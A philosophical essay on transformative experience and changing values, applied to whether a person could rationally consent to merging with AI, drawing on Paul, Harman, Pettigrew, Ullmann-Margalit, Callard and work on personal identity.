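Paul's critics have mostly disputed the claim that someone who doesn't know what an experience is like doesn't know how good it would be. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, imagines a box that many people have opened. Each had an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated and is glad to have opened it. They do not seem deluded, and their lives appear more fulfilling. Someone who has never opened the box has no idea what the experience would be like, but has good reason to open it.

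*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) uses a similar case, a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair. Entry is free, and all of its several thousand customers have greatly valued the experience, so a person can rationally choose to enter without knowing what it is like. The paper applies the same reasoning to bad experiences. People who have never been tortured do not know what it is like, but they can rationally turn down an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it.

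Testimony is only one source of evidence. Dougherty and colleagues also describe a dog racing along a beach with its tail wagging. Anyone watching can tell that the dog is having a good time without knowing what it is like to be a dog. People can reason from similar experiences too. Someone who has hated every intensely salty, savoury food they have tried will probably hate Vegemite.

They add that Paul's original argument would rule out too much. Most decisions have some chance of leading to an experience the person has never had, so the argument would make nearly all of them impossible to make rationally. For example, accepting a first date might one day lead to parenthood. If a single outcome of unknown value is enough to block the calculation, nobody can rationally accept or decline the date.

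Harman also denies that parenthood is as mysterious as Paul says. Her feelings for a sister seven years younger were partly parental, and she had watched a close friend raise a baby. When she became a mother, she felt much as she had imagined. Harman distinguishes not knowing which path parenthood will take, such as whether the baby will sleep well, from not knowing what any particular path would be like. Everybody lacks the first kind of knowledge, and decision theory is designed to handle that, but Paul's argument requires people to lack the second kind.

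In *What Imagination Teaches*, the philosopher Amy Kind (2018) argues that the limits of imagination are partly a matter of skill. She describes "imaginative scaffolding", in which people add to, subtract from and modify experiences they have already had. Some people are extraordinarily good at it. The inventor Nikola Tesla designed and ran machines in his head, and the animal scientist Temple Grandin tested cattle-handling equipment in hers before anyone built it. Many people who say that nobody can imagine parental love before having a child may have spent only a few minutes trying.

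Scaffolding from familiar experiences could help people imagine a small enhancement. Most people know how it feels to think more clearly after a good night's sleep, or to master a subject that once baffled them, and they can picture having more of the same. Scaffolding helps less with imagining a mind far beyond their own. Tesla could imagine his machines because he understood the physics, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how an enhanced mind would work. A person also could not imagine a much better mathematician's reasoning in any detail without doing the mathematics.

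Kind grants that even skilled imaginers may be unable to imagine some experiences, such as having an electric or magnetic sense. She reasonably thinks these matter little to everyday decisions, but a merger that feeds a computer's signals into a human brain may well be one of the exceptions.

Some experimental evidence supports the optimists. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. But such a study can cover only changes that people have already lived through. The closest evidence on whether people can foresee how they will change comes from interviews such as Tubig and Klein's.

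### Paul's answers and the problem of reference classes

Paul replies that if Harman really did know what parenthood would be like, it was not transformative for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, whether an experience is transformative may depend on who has it. This protects the definition, but the argument then applies to fewer people and fewer choices. Randell, in *Familiar transformative experiences*, also questions how these experiences could be epistemically transformative if people can imagine them in advance.

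Paul's answer to the mystery box is that a person who relies on other people's verdicts is not choosing based on what the experience would be like. She thinks major personal choices should be authentic, which for her means that people must work out the value of an outcome from their own point of view. In her example, Sally has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because the evidence shows that it would not maximise her utility, which Paul considers a bizarre way to decide.

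Dougherty and colleagues do not find it bizarre, because Sally has learned something about how well parenthood would satisfy her own preferences and has changed her mind. She is still pursuing what she wants, even though she did not work out how to get it by imagining herself as a mother. This seems right as an account of rationality. Authenticity in Paul's sense may be worth having, but a choice can be rational without it. *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017) likewise notes that Paul's conclusion assumes a way of making decisions that Paul sees as a "cultural paradigm".

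Sarah Moss (2018) offers a defence of Paul that does not depend on authenticity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers describe giving birth as miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. If a pregnant woman is going to decline one, or cannot rule it out, she does not know that her own chance of a miraculous experience is 50 per cent. She may belong to what Moss calls an alternative reference class, a group for whom the general figure is wrong.

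A volunteer for merger would have this problem even if she could ask many earlier recipients. Suppose that nearly all of the first thousand people to receive an advanced implant were paralysed, and that 90 per cent of them say it improved their lives. A healthy engineer cannot assume that the figure applies to her, because she would not be recovering any lost abilities. She can allow for that difference, but others that nobody thought to record, perhaps in temperament or in how her brain adapts, might matter just as much.

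One possible reply is that decision theory requires only credences, or degrees of belief, rather than knowledge. The engineer could form a credence by adjusting the 90 per cent figure downwards, but it is hard to know by how much. Dougherty and colleagues accept that evidence about life-changing choices is often too sparse or messy to support a precise figure. They borrow an example from Adam Elga in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Some philosophers recommend using a range of probabilities in such cases. Dougherty and colleagues argue that this problem is old and not specific to unknown experiences, but it can still leave someone unable to decide.

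Testimony is also weaker evidence when the change affects the witness's values. Harman warns that being glad something happened does not prove that it made one's life better. Parents can reasonably be glad that their child exists even if their own lives would have gone better without the child. If the mysterious box altered what people cared about, everybody might be glad to have opened it even if they would not have wanted the change beforehand. Which set of values should decide is the subject of the next section, but the engineer already has a reason to look at how recipients behave as well as how satisfied they are.

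Paul's own solution is for people to choose based on whether they want to discover the new life and who they will become, instead of on what that life would be like. Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this. If the unknown value of living the new life can outweigh everything else, it could presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. Curiosity would also be a poor reason for a merger in which other people bear much of the risk.

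### Merging for the world's sake

Someone who merges to reduce the risk from AI is not choosing mainly on the basis of what merged life would be like, so the choice does not meet Paul's condition. Paul accepts that moral considerations can decide a choice without knowledge of the experience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as part of her reply to critics. In Harman's example, a woman who knows that having a child now would leave relatives in her care without enough food does not need to imagine motherhood to see that she should wait.

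A bad enough alternative can have a similar effect even when the choice is personal. The philosopher Rachel McKinnon (2015) discusses people considering gender transition who face severe depression and a risk of suicide if they do not transition. They may not know what life after transition will be like, but they know enough about the alternative to choose rationally. Proponents of merger could argue that a future controlled by a hostile superintelligence is bad enough to justify merging without knowing what merged life is like.

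Lyreskog and McKeown anticipate an appeal to what is good for society, which they call social rationality. They reply that if an enhancement is not rational for the person who undergoes it, this casts doubt on its importance for society. This reply is not very convincing, because donating a kidney can be a good idea even if the donor expects no personal benefit.

Paul also argues that even when the other features of an outcome are known, its unknown subjective value could be so good or so bad that it outweighs them. This is plausible when the choice mainly affects the chooser, but much less so when one volunteer's quality of life is weighed against the safety of eight billion people. If everyone were to merge, however, the quality of merged life would affect billions of people and could matter as much as the risk from AI.

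For a single volunteer, the more serious uncertainty is whether they would still want to protect everyone else. A simple calculation with purely illustrative figures shows how much depends on it. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 100 units and has a 10 per cent chance of happening. If the volunteer merges, the chance falls to 6 per cent, but there is a probability q that the merger corrupts their values, at a further cost of 20. Then

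EV(decline) = −0.10 × 100 = −10

EV(merge) = −0.06 × 100 − 20q = −6 − 20q

Merging reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 4, so it is worthwhile only if 20q is less than 4, that is, if q is below 20 per cent.

The calculation can also include the volunteer's own experience. If merged life is worse than ordinary life by s, the limit on q becomes (4 − s)/20. One person's misery is tiny on a scale where 100 is a global catastrophe. Even if s were 0.001, the limit would fall only from 20 to 19.995 per cent. If everyone merged and their lives became worse, s might be 3, and the limit would be 5 per cent.

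The harm from corruption matters more. The figure of 20 is right only if a merged person with bad values would do much less damage than a hostile AI. If they could cause the same catastrophe, the harm would be 100, and merging would be worthwhile only if q were below 4 per cent. Assuming a catastrophe far worse than 100 would not help the case for merging, because the harm from corruption would rise with it. When the two harms are equal, the chance of corruption has to be smaller than the reduction in risk, however large the catastrophe is.

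So the decision depends on estimating q, the chance of corruption. Paul's argument has less force here, because other people can observe whether merged people still keep their promises, tell the truth and care about strangers without knowing what merged life feels like. If q were 20 per cent, the probability that 14 recipients all kept their values would be 0.8^14, or about 4.4 per cent. Fourteen carefully studied recipients with no sign of corruption would therefore be fairly good evidence that q is below 20 per cent.

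That result depends on demanding assumptions. The recipients' outcomes must be independent, which they would not be if all the devices ran the same faulty software. Observers must be able to recognise corruption. If they noticed only half the cases, they would need 29 clean results instead of 14, and a recipient much more intelligent than the observers might hide nearly all the evidence. The recipients must also belong to the same reference class as the volunteer. Results from patients who control a cursor with an implant are very weak evidence about people who share most of their thinking with an AI. The first people to try a full merger would have to consent before any of this evidence existed.

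Without such evidence, a volunteer may only be able to place q between, say, 5 and 40 per cent. Merging is better than declining by 3 units if q is 5 per cent, but worse by 4 if q is 40 per cent. At the midpoint, 22.5 per cent, merging would be slightly worse than declining, but the evidence would give no reason to prefer that estimate to 15 per cent, at which merging would be better.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) suggested that when people cannot make a big decision rationally, they can still act reasonably by making the change less abrupt and keeping a way back. A couple might live together before they marry. A volunteer for merger could begin with a limited device that surgeons can remove, while people who knew them beforehand watch for changes. This would provide some evidence about q if the limited device had effects like those of the full merger, and if the volunteer,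 once changed, still wanted to go back if something had gone wrong.

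## Whose values count when the choice changes values

A volunteer who starts with a removable device will go back only if she still wants to, and the device may change what she wants. Before merging, she would rather stay as she is, but she expects that afterwards she would be delighted and would refuse to have the device removed. Even if she knew exactly what merged life was like, she would not know how to choose, because she would still have to judge how good that life is, and her present and merged selves would rate it differently.

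### Big decisions

In *Big Decisions*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) thought that decision theory fails for choices big enough to change the person who makes them. She compared the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or the largest things in space. Decision theory likewise works for middle-sized decisions, such as which car to buy, but is little help to a shopper facing two identical tins of soup, who has no reason to prefer either.

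A big decision, in Edna Ullmann-Margalit's sense, changes the beliefs and desires at the core of who someone is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her description of the change as "irrevocable". The person makes the decision knowingly, and the life they turned down continues to matter to them.

Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who put off having children because parenthood had made all his friends boring. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. She calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person did not want the preferences that New Person was content to have. She does not say whether the man chose rightly, but asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" Each of them could choose rationally by his own preferences, but decision theory has no rule for which of them should choose.

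In an earlier essay, *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit contrasted "opting" (making a big decision deliberately) with "converting" and "drifting". Converts find that their outlook has changed, often suddenly, without having weighed the alternatives. The change need not be religious, and her later examples include converts to and from communism. People who drift take a series of ordinary steps and notice only afterwards that their lives have changed direction.

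Merger could happen in any of these ways. Someone who signs a consent form for a permanent implant is opting. If a software update suddenly made an implant recipient devoted to the company that made the implant, that would be a conversion. Someone who hands a little more of their thinking to an AI system each month is drifting. Only opting gives a doctor an obvious moment to ask whether the person agrees to a change in their values as well as to the surgery.

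### Averaging over a person's selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he knew that parenthood might change what he valued. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he argues that decision theory can handle such choices if it treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group, as a chief executive decides for a company, until the next self takes over. In a 2021 post of the same title on the blog Open for Debate, he describes the present self as having something like a moral duty to the others. The present self must give some weight to future selves, who will live with the result, and to past selves if it benefits from their sacrifices.

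Judging a choice only by the values a person holds now can give silly results. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. Erik loves frightening rides now but probably won't at ninety, so his enthusiasm now is a poor reason to pay. Judging only by the person's later values is no better, because it would justify any change that made people approve of it afterwards.

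Pettigrew therefore averages the values of all the selves. If s is a complete description of how things might turn out, including how the person's values develop, its value to the group is

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

Each U is the value one self gives to the life described in s, and the weights α sum to 1. The person should then choose the option with the highest expected value V, calculated in the usual way but with U(s) as the value of each outcome.

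The probabilities come from the present self alone. All the selves want to believe what is true, so none of them can complain if the present self relies on the best evidence it has. They share no such aim for values, at least if there is no single correct set of them, so a later self could reasonably complain if the present self consulted only its own values.

Suppose the volunteer's present self values staying at 6 and merging at 2. If she merges, her merged self will value having merged at 10. If she stays, her values will not change, so her later self will also value staying at 6. Leaving out her past selves, let w be the weight of her present self and 1 − w the weight of her later self. Then

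V(stay) = 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

V(merge) = 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w

Merging scores higher if w, the weight on her present self, is below 0.5. With a weight of 0.7, merging scores 4.4 and she should not merge. With a weight of 0.3, it scores 7.6 and she should merge, even though she does not now want to.

Pettigrew's own example has the same structure. Aneri would find police work frustrating now, but would probably come to value conformity if she trained as a police officer, and he cites research suggesting that police training has this effect. People already make choices that reshape their values to suit their circumstances, and other people do not usually consider them irrational for it. An implant differs because its makers could have far more control over the new values.

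### How a contented mind can outvote its predecessor

Now suppose the merged self values merging at 100. The score for merging becomes

V(merge) = 2w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 98w

which is above 6 unless w exceeds about 0.96. The volunteer's present values could have 95 per cent of the weight and still lose. Giving them more does not solve the problem. At a weight of 99 per cent, a merged self that valued merging at anything over 402 would still outvote them. Unless the present self has all the weight, some level of later enthusiasm is always enough.

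The merged life that scores 100 need not contain more friendship, knowledge or achievement than the one that scores 10. The merged person only has to value that life more intensely, and a device that acts on the brain might produce the intensity. A manufacturer could then make merger rational for almost anyone by making its users adore being merged. If the volunteer had wanted to merge to protect other people, this new attachment might outweigh her concern for them.

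Pettigrew recognises a version of this problem. Suppose someone can either campaign against oppression in her society or train herself to like it. She now values the oppressive society at 2 and the improved one at 6. If one past, one present and one future self have equal weight, she should train herself to like the oppressive society as long as her future self would value it at more than 14. He calls such conclusions "monstrous" in some cases. Giving no weight to selves with impermissible values would deal with the worst cases, but not with people who merely sell out.

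His answer is to give a later self less weight the further its values are from the present self's, counting only values that bear on the decision. As the merged self becomes more extreme, its influence shrinks. He says of a similar case that the two effects "balance out", but whether they do depends on how fast the weight falls. Let d be the amount by which the merged self values merging more than the present self does, so that d is 8 in the first example and 98 in the second. Then

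V(merge) = 2 + (weight of merged self) × d

and merging beats staying only if the weight times d is more than 4. If the weight is 1/(1 + √d), the moderately pleased merged self gets 26 per cent and merging scores 4.1, so the volunteer stays. The ecstatic one gets only 9 per cent, but merging scores 11, so she merges. If the weight is 4/(4 + d) instead, the merged self can never add as much as 4, and she stays however ecstatic it would be. The discount has to shrink the weight at least as fast as the values diverge, and Pettigrew's reasons for having a discount do not settle its rate.

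A steep discount on later values also counts against changes for the better. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Fernando, who can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Discounting his later values gives the attractive result that he should commit himself to charity. But Burri also invents Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity later, and the same discount gives less weight to her later, more generous values.

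This is a serious difficulty for the augmentation strategy, which aims to create minds that understand more than ours do. A wiser mind might disagree with the volunteer as much as a corrupted one would, and a measure of distance cannot distinguish the two. Burri also points out that the only strictly rational requirement on the weights is that they add up to 1. Other considerations may make some weights more reasonable than others, but the volunteer could meet this requirement whether or not they merged.

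Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that every option leads to the same number of selves. An upload that ran for a thousand years, or that its operators copied many times, would not fit this assumption. If every self's values had equal weight, those of the later selves would together outweigh those of the only self who could have refused to upload.

### Putting both selves on one scale

The calculations above also assume that 10 means the same thing to the volunteer before and after she merges. Paul (2022), whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, doubts that such comparisons between selves are meaningful. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like third parties, when people deciding about their own futures try to see those futures as theirs.

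Pettigrew can reply that his weights reflect how closely the selves are connected, which is not how people usually treat strangers. But the objection is hard to dismiss in the case of merger. If the merged mind is like a third party, the volunteer may owe it nothing before it exists, because nobody has a duty to create a person just because that person would enjoy life. Whether the merged mind would still be her is a separate question about personal identity.

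Comparing the selves is difficult because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Decision theorists measure how strongly someone wants an outcome by the gambles they would accept to get it, which shows only how that person's own wants compare with one another. If the merged self's scale had the same zero as the volunteer's present scale but units a tenth of the size, its 100 would be only 10 on hers. The weight her present self needs to prevent the merger would then fall from 96 per cent back to 50.

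One simple remedy is to set every self's worst possible outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Pettigrew rejects this using the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying tortures. Each new torture becomes the zero point and raises the scores of his other outcomes, though he does not like them any better. A merged mind that could conceive of far better and worse lives than ours would have the same problem. The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by imagining being each of them, but Paul denies that people can imagine being a self that a transformative experience has changed.

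Pettigrew's solution, which he calls matching intervals, is to compare differences in value. Suppose that before merging, the volunteer valued living near her sister 8 units more than living far away. After merging, she judges that her opinion of merged life has risen by exactly that much. Merged life was worth 2 to her before, so it is now worth 10 on the old scale. This match and a second one, for a different outcome, together fix the zero and the unit of her new scale.

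People may well be able to make such judgements about a change of career. For merger, the method relies on the merged person remembering how strongly she used to want things, and the device may have altered those memories or her feelings about them. The volunteer also needs the answer before she decides whether to merge. She could ask earlier recipients, but she would have to trust their memories in the same way.

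Pettigrew's method also requires the volunteer to describe the outcomes in enough detail. He imagines adopting a girl, Sophie, who is equally likely to turn out an introvert or an extrovert. If he treats being Sophie's parent as a single outcome, all his selves value it at 2 and value not adopting at 1, so he should adopt. If he treats parenting an introvert and parenting an extrovert as separate outcomes and gives his selves equal weight, adopting scores 0, so he should not adopt.

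The reversal happens because the method combines a later self's values with the present self's beliefs. In five years he might be 75 per cent confident that Sophie is an extrovert, and value raising an extrovert at 6 and an introvert at −10. Using his beliefs and values at that time, parenthood would be worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 2. But combining those later values with his present belief that the chances are equal gives 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.

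His remedy is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves cares about. A prospective father can make a decent attempt at that, but someone considering a very large enhancement cannot, because the enhanced mind may care about distinctions that no present human can draw.

Briggs (2015), who first raised the problem of comparing a person's own selves, offers an alternative based on prudence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach prioritises preferences the person actually has at some point over those they would have had if they had chosen differently, without favouring the present over the future. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, instead excludes how someone would have felt about a life if they had never led it. On Bykvist's view, the low opinion of merging that the volunteer would have kept by not merging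 does not count against merging.

Briggs's approach answers the argument that declining to merge would deprive the volunteer's merged self of a life she would have loved. If the volunteer declines, that self never exists, so no one is deprived. If she merges, her earlier reluctance and her later delight both count, because both are actual preferences. But she cannot know which preferences will be actual until she has decided, and she would still need a common scale to weigh her reluctance against her delight.

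### When being glad afterwards is evidence

People often make decisions by asking whether they will be glad afterwards, which seems to require no numbers. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) begins with a case where this works. Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema, realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should.

The same reasoning can lead to bad decisions. A fourteen-year-old considering having a baby can correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad to have had it, but she should still wait. Someone could take a drug that leads them to make terrible choices and still be happy they took it. In Harman's case closest to merger, a person is considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She does not mind being lazy and likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher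 and more obedient, and she would come to value the change. Harman argues that her later approval is not a good reason to enlist, though it may look like one.

Harman suggests that the reasoning depends on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, people should prefer something now if they reasonably expect that they will reasonably prefer it later and will be in no worse a position to judge it then. The gladness that the drug causes would not count, because the drug leaves people worse at judging. But the teenager's love for her child would be perfectly reasonable, and Harman rejects the principle as a general rule.

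One problem is that people may be glad whichever option they choose. The teenager who waits will love the child she has later and be glad she waited. The volunteer's later self would be glad of the choice whether or not it had merged, so asking about gladness would support either choice.

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) uses the story of an old French circus clown, one of the Fratellini family, to illustrate how little such approval can show. The clown said on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. He was grateful, but only because the injury had helped make him someone who valued being a clown above everything else. Howard concludes that predicted attitudes can help justify a decision made for someone else only if the decision-maker considers the attitudes every available option would produce. The clown's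 father should also have asked how his son would have felt about growing up with unbroken legs.

Pettigrew goes further and argues that reasoning from later gladness is always mistaken, because it compares the wrong things. Such reasoning relies on whether the merged self will prefer merging to staying. On his theory, the volunteer should compare how much the merged self will value merging with how much the unmerged self will value staying. He imagines a cafeteria with two set menus, each starting with a pill that changes diners' tastes. The first pill makes them love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and they are then served the sorbet. The second makes them hate both, the chocolate slightly less, and they are then served the chocolate. Everyone who picks the first menu will wish they had chocolate instead, but that menu is obviously better because they will love what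 they eat, while those who pick the second will hate it.

That shows that later preferences do not settle the matter, but they can still be evidence. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that merger corrupts a recipient's values. If 95 per cent of uncorrupted recipients would be glad they merged, and 90 per cent of corrupted ones would be too, then the chance that a glad recipient is corrupted is

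(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 19.1 per cent

Observers have learned almost nothing from the recipient's gladness. If only 10 per cent of corrupted recipients would be glad, the chance that this recipient was corrupted would fall to 2.6 per cent. Later endorsement is therefore good evidence about harms that leave people able and willing to complain, such as headaches or a worse memory, but poor evidence about damage to the standards by which they judge.

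Philosophers and economists have long debated a similar problem, that of adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the options they have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that very deprived people may report being satisfied because they have learned not to want more, so their satisfaction does not show that their lives are going well.

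Recipients of an irreversible implant would have a strong motive to adapt their wants to it. Elster suggested that wants are less suspect when people are free to act otherwise, because necessity cannot then have produced them. Approval would therefore be better evidence from someone who could have the device removed than from someone who could not. Doctors could also switch the device off for a while and ask recipients again whether they approve of it. If they approved only while it was on, that would be a warning, although they might have good reasons that they could not understand with the device off.

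But an adapted preference is not necessarily bad. Satisfying it may be best for the person who now has it, even if the earlier person would have done better to choose something else. Outsiders can also be too quick to explain away other people's contentment. Harman discusses parents who decide against a cochlear implant because they expect to be glad that their child grew up deaf. She thinks this is a mistake, partly because she considers it worse to be deaf than to hear. Howard does not share that view and notes that many members of the Deaf community reject it. Unmerged people might misjudge a good merged life for similar reasons.

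### Learning and corruption

The way a change in values came about might show whether it was for the better, even if neither the strength of the later self's approval nor the distance between the later self's values and present ones can. Some people want their values to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity, as his friend Gail does. He expects that spending time with her will change him. If it does, he will have values that his earlier self wanted. Ullmann-Margalit's reluctant father also got new values, but his earlier self had wanted to avoid them.

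Requiring the earlier self's approval would protect the volunteer from some kinds of corruption, but it is too strict as a general test. People who lose a prejudice they grew up with have often done so by meeting people they had misjudged or noticing that their beliefs were false, even if their earlier selves would have been horrified by the prospect. An implant that weakened disgust might produce the same tolerant opinions, but it could just as easily remove disgust at cruelty. The people who learned were responding to facts that justified their new attitude, and would have responded differently to different facts.

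In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can rationally pursue values they do not yet have. Her example is someone who takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music is worth more than she can yet hear in it. Her current pleasure in the music does not justify the effort, and she cannot yet fully appreciate the value that would. In Callard's account, she acts on a "proleptic" reason, one based on an incomplete grasp of a value that she expects to understand better later. Such aspirants know that their understanding is defective, and they work to improve it over months or years with the help of teachers, practice and imitation.

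Callard thinks that Ullmann-Margalit and Paul make such changes seem more mysterious than they are by focusing on a single moment of decision. Nobody comes to love music just by deciding to at one moment. On this account, a merger could count as learning if the volunteer gradually came to understand what she was beginning to care about and did much of the work herself. An AI system could help as a teacher. An operation that gave her a complete set of new values overnight would not be aspiration, however much she liked them.

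However, aspirants have to defer somewhat to their future selves, who are supposed to understand the value better. That is reasonable in a music class, where there is something to hear and independent listeners can confirm it. But a cult recruit may also study hard and feel that each stage brings deeper insight, so effort and sincerity don't show that the change is a good one. Somebody has to judge whether what the person is learning to value is worth valuing. A long series of changes can go wrong even if the person agrees to every one.

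Tests of idealised reflection assess the values a person has ended up with rather than how they came to hold them. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in the 1980s that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and fully rational version of them would want their actual self to want. Yudkowsky applied a related idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should aim to do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act on those wishes where they converged and hold back where they conflicted.

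This kind of test would compare the merged self's values with those the volunteer's present self would have reached through better information and clearer thinking. Whether the merged self valued merging at 10 or at 100 would make no difference. The test's results also differ from those of Callard's account in some cases. If an operation suddenly made the volunteer care more about distant strangers, and she would have reached the same attitude after years of reflection, the new value would pass the test even though she had not learned it. The cult member's devotion would fail, however gradually it developed, if accurate information about the cult would end it.

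Idealised reflection may not give a single answer, because the result may depend on the order in which the imagined person learns things. Connie Rosati has also questioned why people should defer to an idealised self whose personality may be very different from theirs. Imagining what someone would want if they "thought faster" also means imagining them cognitively enhanced. The test assumes that their thinking can improve without corrupting their values, which is what the volunteer needs to find out.

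It is also unclear who could carry out the test. The merged self might claim to be the wiser version of the volunteer that the test describes, but a corrupted self could make the same claim. A separate AI could do the extrapolation only if its developers had already aligned it well enough for people to trust the result. Unmerged people could make a rough attempt, but only for changes they could understand.

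Yudkowsky's proposal could help them because it distinguishes extrapolated wishes by their "distance" from the present person. A wish is close if she would accept it as soon as someone explained the facts, and distant if she would find it incomprehensible. If a merged researcher comes to believe that insects suffer and that people should treat them better, and she can show her unmerged colleagues the evidence, they can check it and perhaps change their minds too. But if she concludes that humanity's consent no longer matters, for reasons that no unmerged person could follow, her colleagues could not tell whether she had discovered something true or the merger had destroyed her values. They would have good reason not to give her control over anything they could not take back.

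## Whether the person who consents survives the change

The calculations that gave a volunteer's present and merged selves a share of the vote assumed that both were the same person. But merger might end her life and leave somebody else with her memories. In that case, another person would get the better future the clinic promised her, and by signing the consent form she would be agreeing to her own death.

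When people say that someone has become a different person, they usually mean that her character has changed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, Baffles loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in temperament, and we might ask whether she is still the person she was. That question makes sense only if Baffles still exists. Philosophers who study the persistence of persons ask a more basic question, whether the person before a change and the person after it are one individual or two. A device could leave Baffles alive but unrecognisable, and perhaps it could also destroy her and leave a replacement her friends could not tell apart from her.

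### Bodies, minds and souls

On bodily accounts of personal identity, a person is a living organism, or a brain, and survives as long as that organism or brain does. An implant beside healthy tissue threatens the person's survival no more than a pacemaker would. Gradually replacing neurons with electronics is a greater threat. Organisms constantly renew their own material, and Sauchelli cites the view in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that they persist through the continuity of their internal organisation and need no fixed set of parts. But electronic parts do not grow, feed or repair themselves as cells do, so at some stage too little of the organism would be left for the person to survive. A copied brain, however accurate, would be a different object from the original.

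Psychological accounts hold that a person survives as whoever inherits their memories, beliefs, preferences and capacity for rational thought in the right way. Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early twentieth century have endorsed some version of this. They can point out that many people expect to go with their mind if surgeons transplant their brain into another body, though this expectation also fits the view that a person is a brain. On these accounts, an implant does not threaten a person's survival unless it radically alters their memory or personality. A person can survive the loss of every neuron if the replacements carry on the same mental life, and could even survive as a copy.

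Copies also cause the main difficulty for psychological accounts. If a scanner copies the volunteer's brain without damaging it, two people will remember being her. They cannot both be her, because they are two people and she was one. Some philosophers add that a person survives only if she has a single successor. Others say that she survives as her closest continuer, the successor most closely related to her. On that view, she is the woman who walks away from the scanner, but she would have been the copy if the scan had destroyed her brain. It is odd for the copy's identity to depend on what happens to a different brain.

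On the soul or further-fact view, identity consists in something beyond the body and the mind's contents, and a future person either is the volunteer or is not, with nothing in between. An ordinary implant would presumably leave her soul in place. After neuron replacement or copying, nobody could tell whether the resulting person had her soul, because that person would have the same memories and behavior either way.

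Philosophers are divided. PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of philosophers, reports 44 per cent support for a psychological view, 19 per cent for a biological view and 15 per cent for a further-fact view. But when asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54 per cent of respondents thought that the person would die and 27 per cent that they would survive. That 54 per cent is well above the combined support for the biological and further-fact views, so many respondents must have had another reason for pessimism, perhaps doubt that an emulation would be conscious.

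### Buying a merger without knowing who will wake up

In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a shop in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which augments all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. The customer becomes superintelligent only if she survives the process, so she must keep her essential properties, those without which she would not exist. Knowingly trading one away would be "tantamount to suicide". Philosophers disagree about which properties these are. Watching earlier customers would not settle the question, because whichever theory is correct, the person who emerged would probably remember being the customer and believe that nothing had gone wrong.

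Their argument shows that nobody is entitled to much confidence about whether merger kills people, and Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". A volunteer can still include her uncertainty in an expected-value calculation. If she values the rest of her ordinary life at 10, dying now at 0, and merged life at 30 if she is there to live it, merging is worthwhile for her only if its chance of preserving her is above one in three. For a dying patient whose remaining days are worth 0.1, a chance above one in 300 would be enough. This makes Altman's plan to have his brain uploaded when he dies much easier to defend than a merger in healthy middle age. But the volunteer and the patient would both have to base their estimate of that chance on how plausible they find a philosophical theory, and satisfied reports from a thousand customers should not change it much.

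Many supporters of merger say that the mind is like software, so it can move to new hardware. Turner and Schneider object that a program is an abstract list of instructions, like an equation, and exists nowhere in space or time, whereas minds exist in time and cause people to act. This seems to refute only a careless version of the idea, because a supporter can say that a mind is like a running program, which is a physical process with a time and a place. But that reply makes the copying problem worse, because the same program running on two computers is two separate processes, and so would be two minds.

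The merged being might also have no experiences. Turner and Schneider treat this as a separate worry, because an upload could be conscious without being the volunteer. If chips replaced the parts of her brain that produce consciousness but could not produce it themselves, the result would be what philosophers call a zombie, a being that acts like a person but feels nothing. For the volunteer, that would be as bad as death. It might matter less to everyone else if the zombie still reliably protected them.

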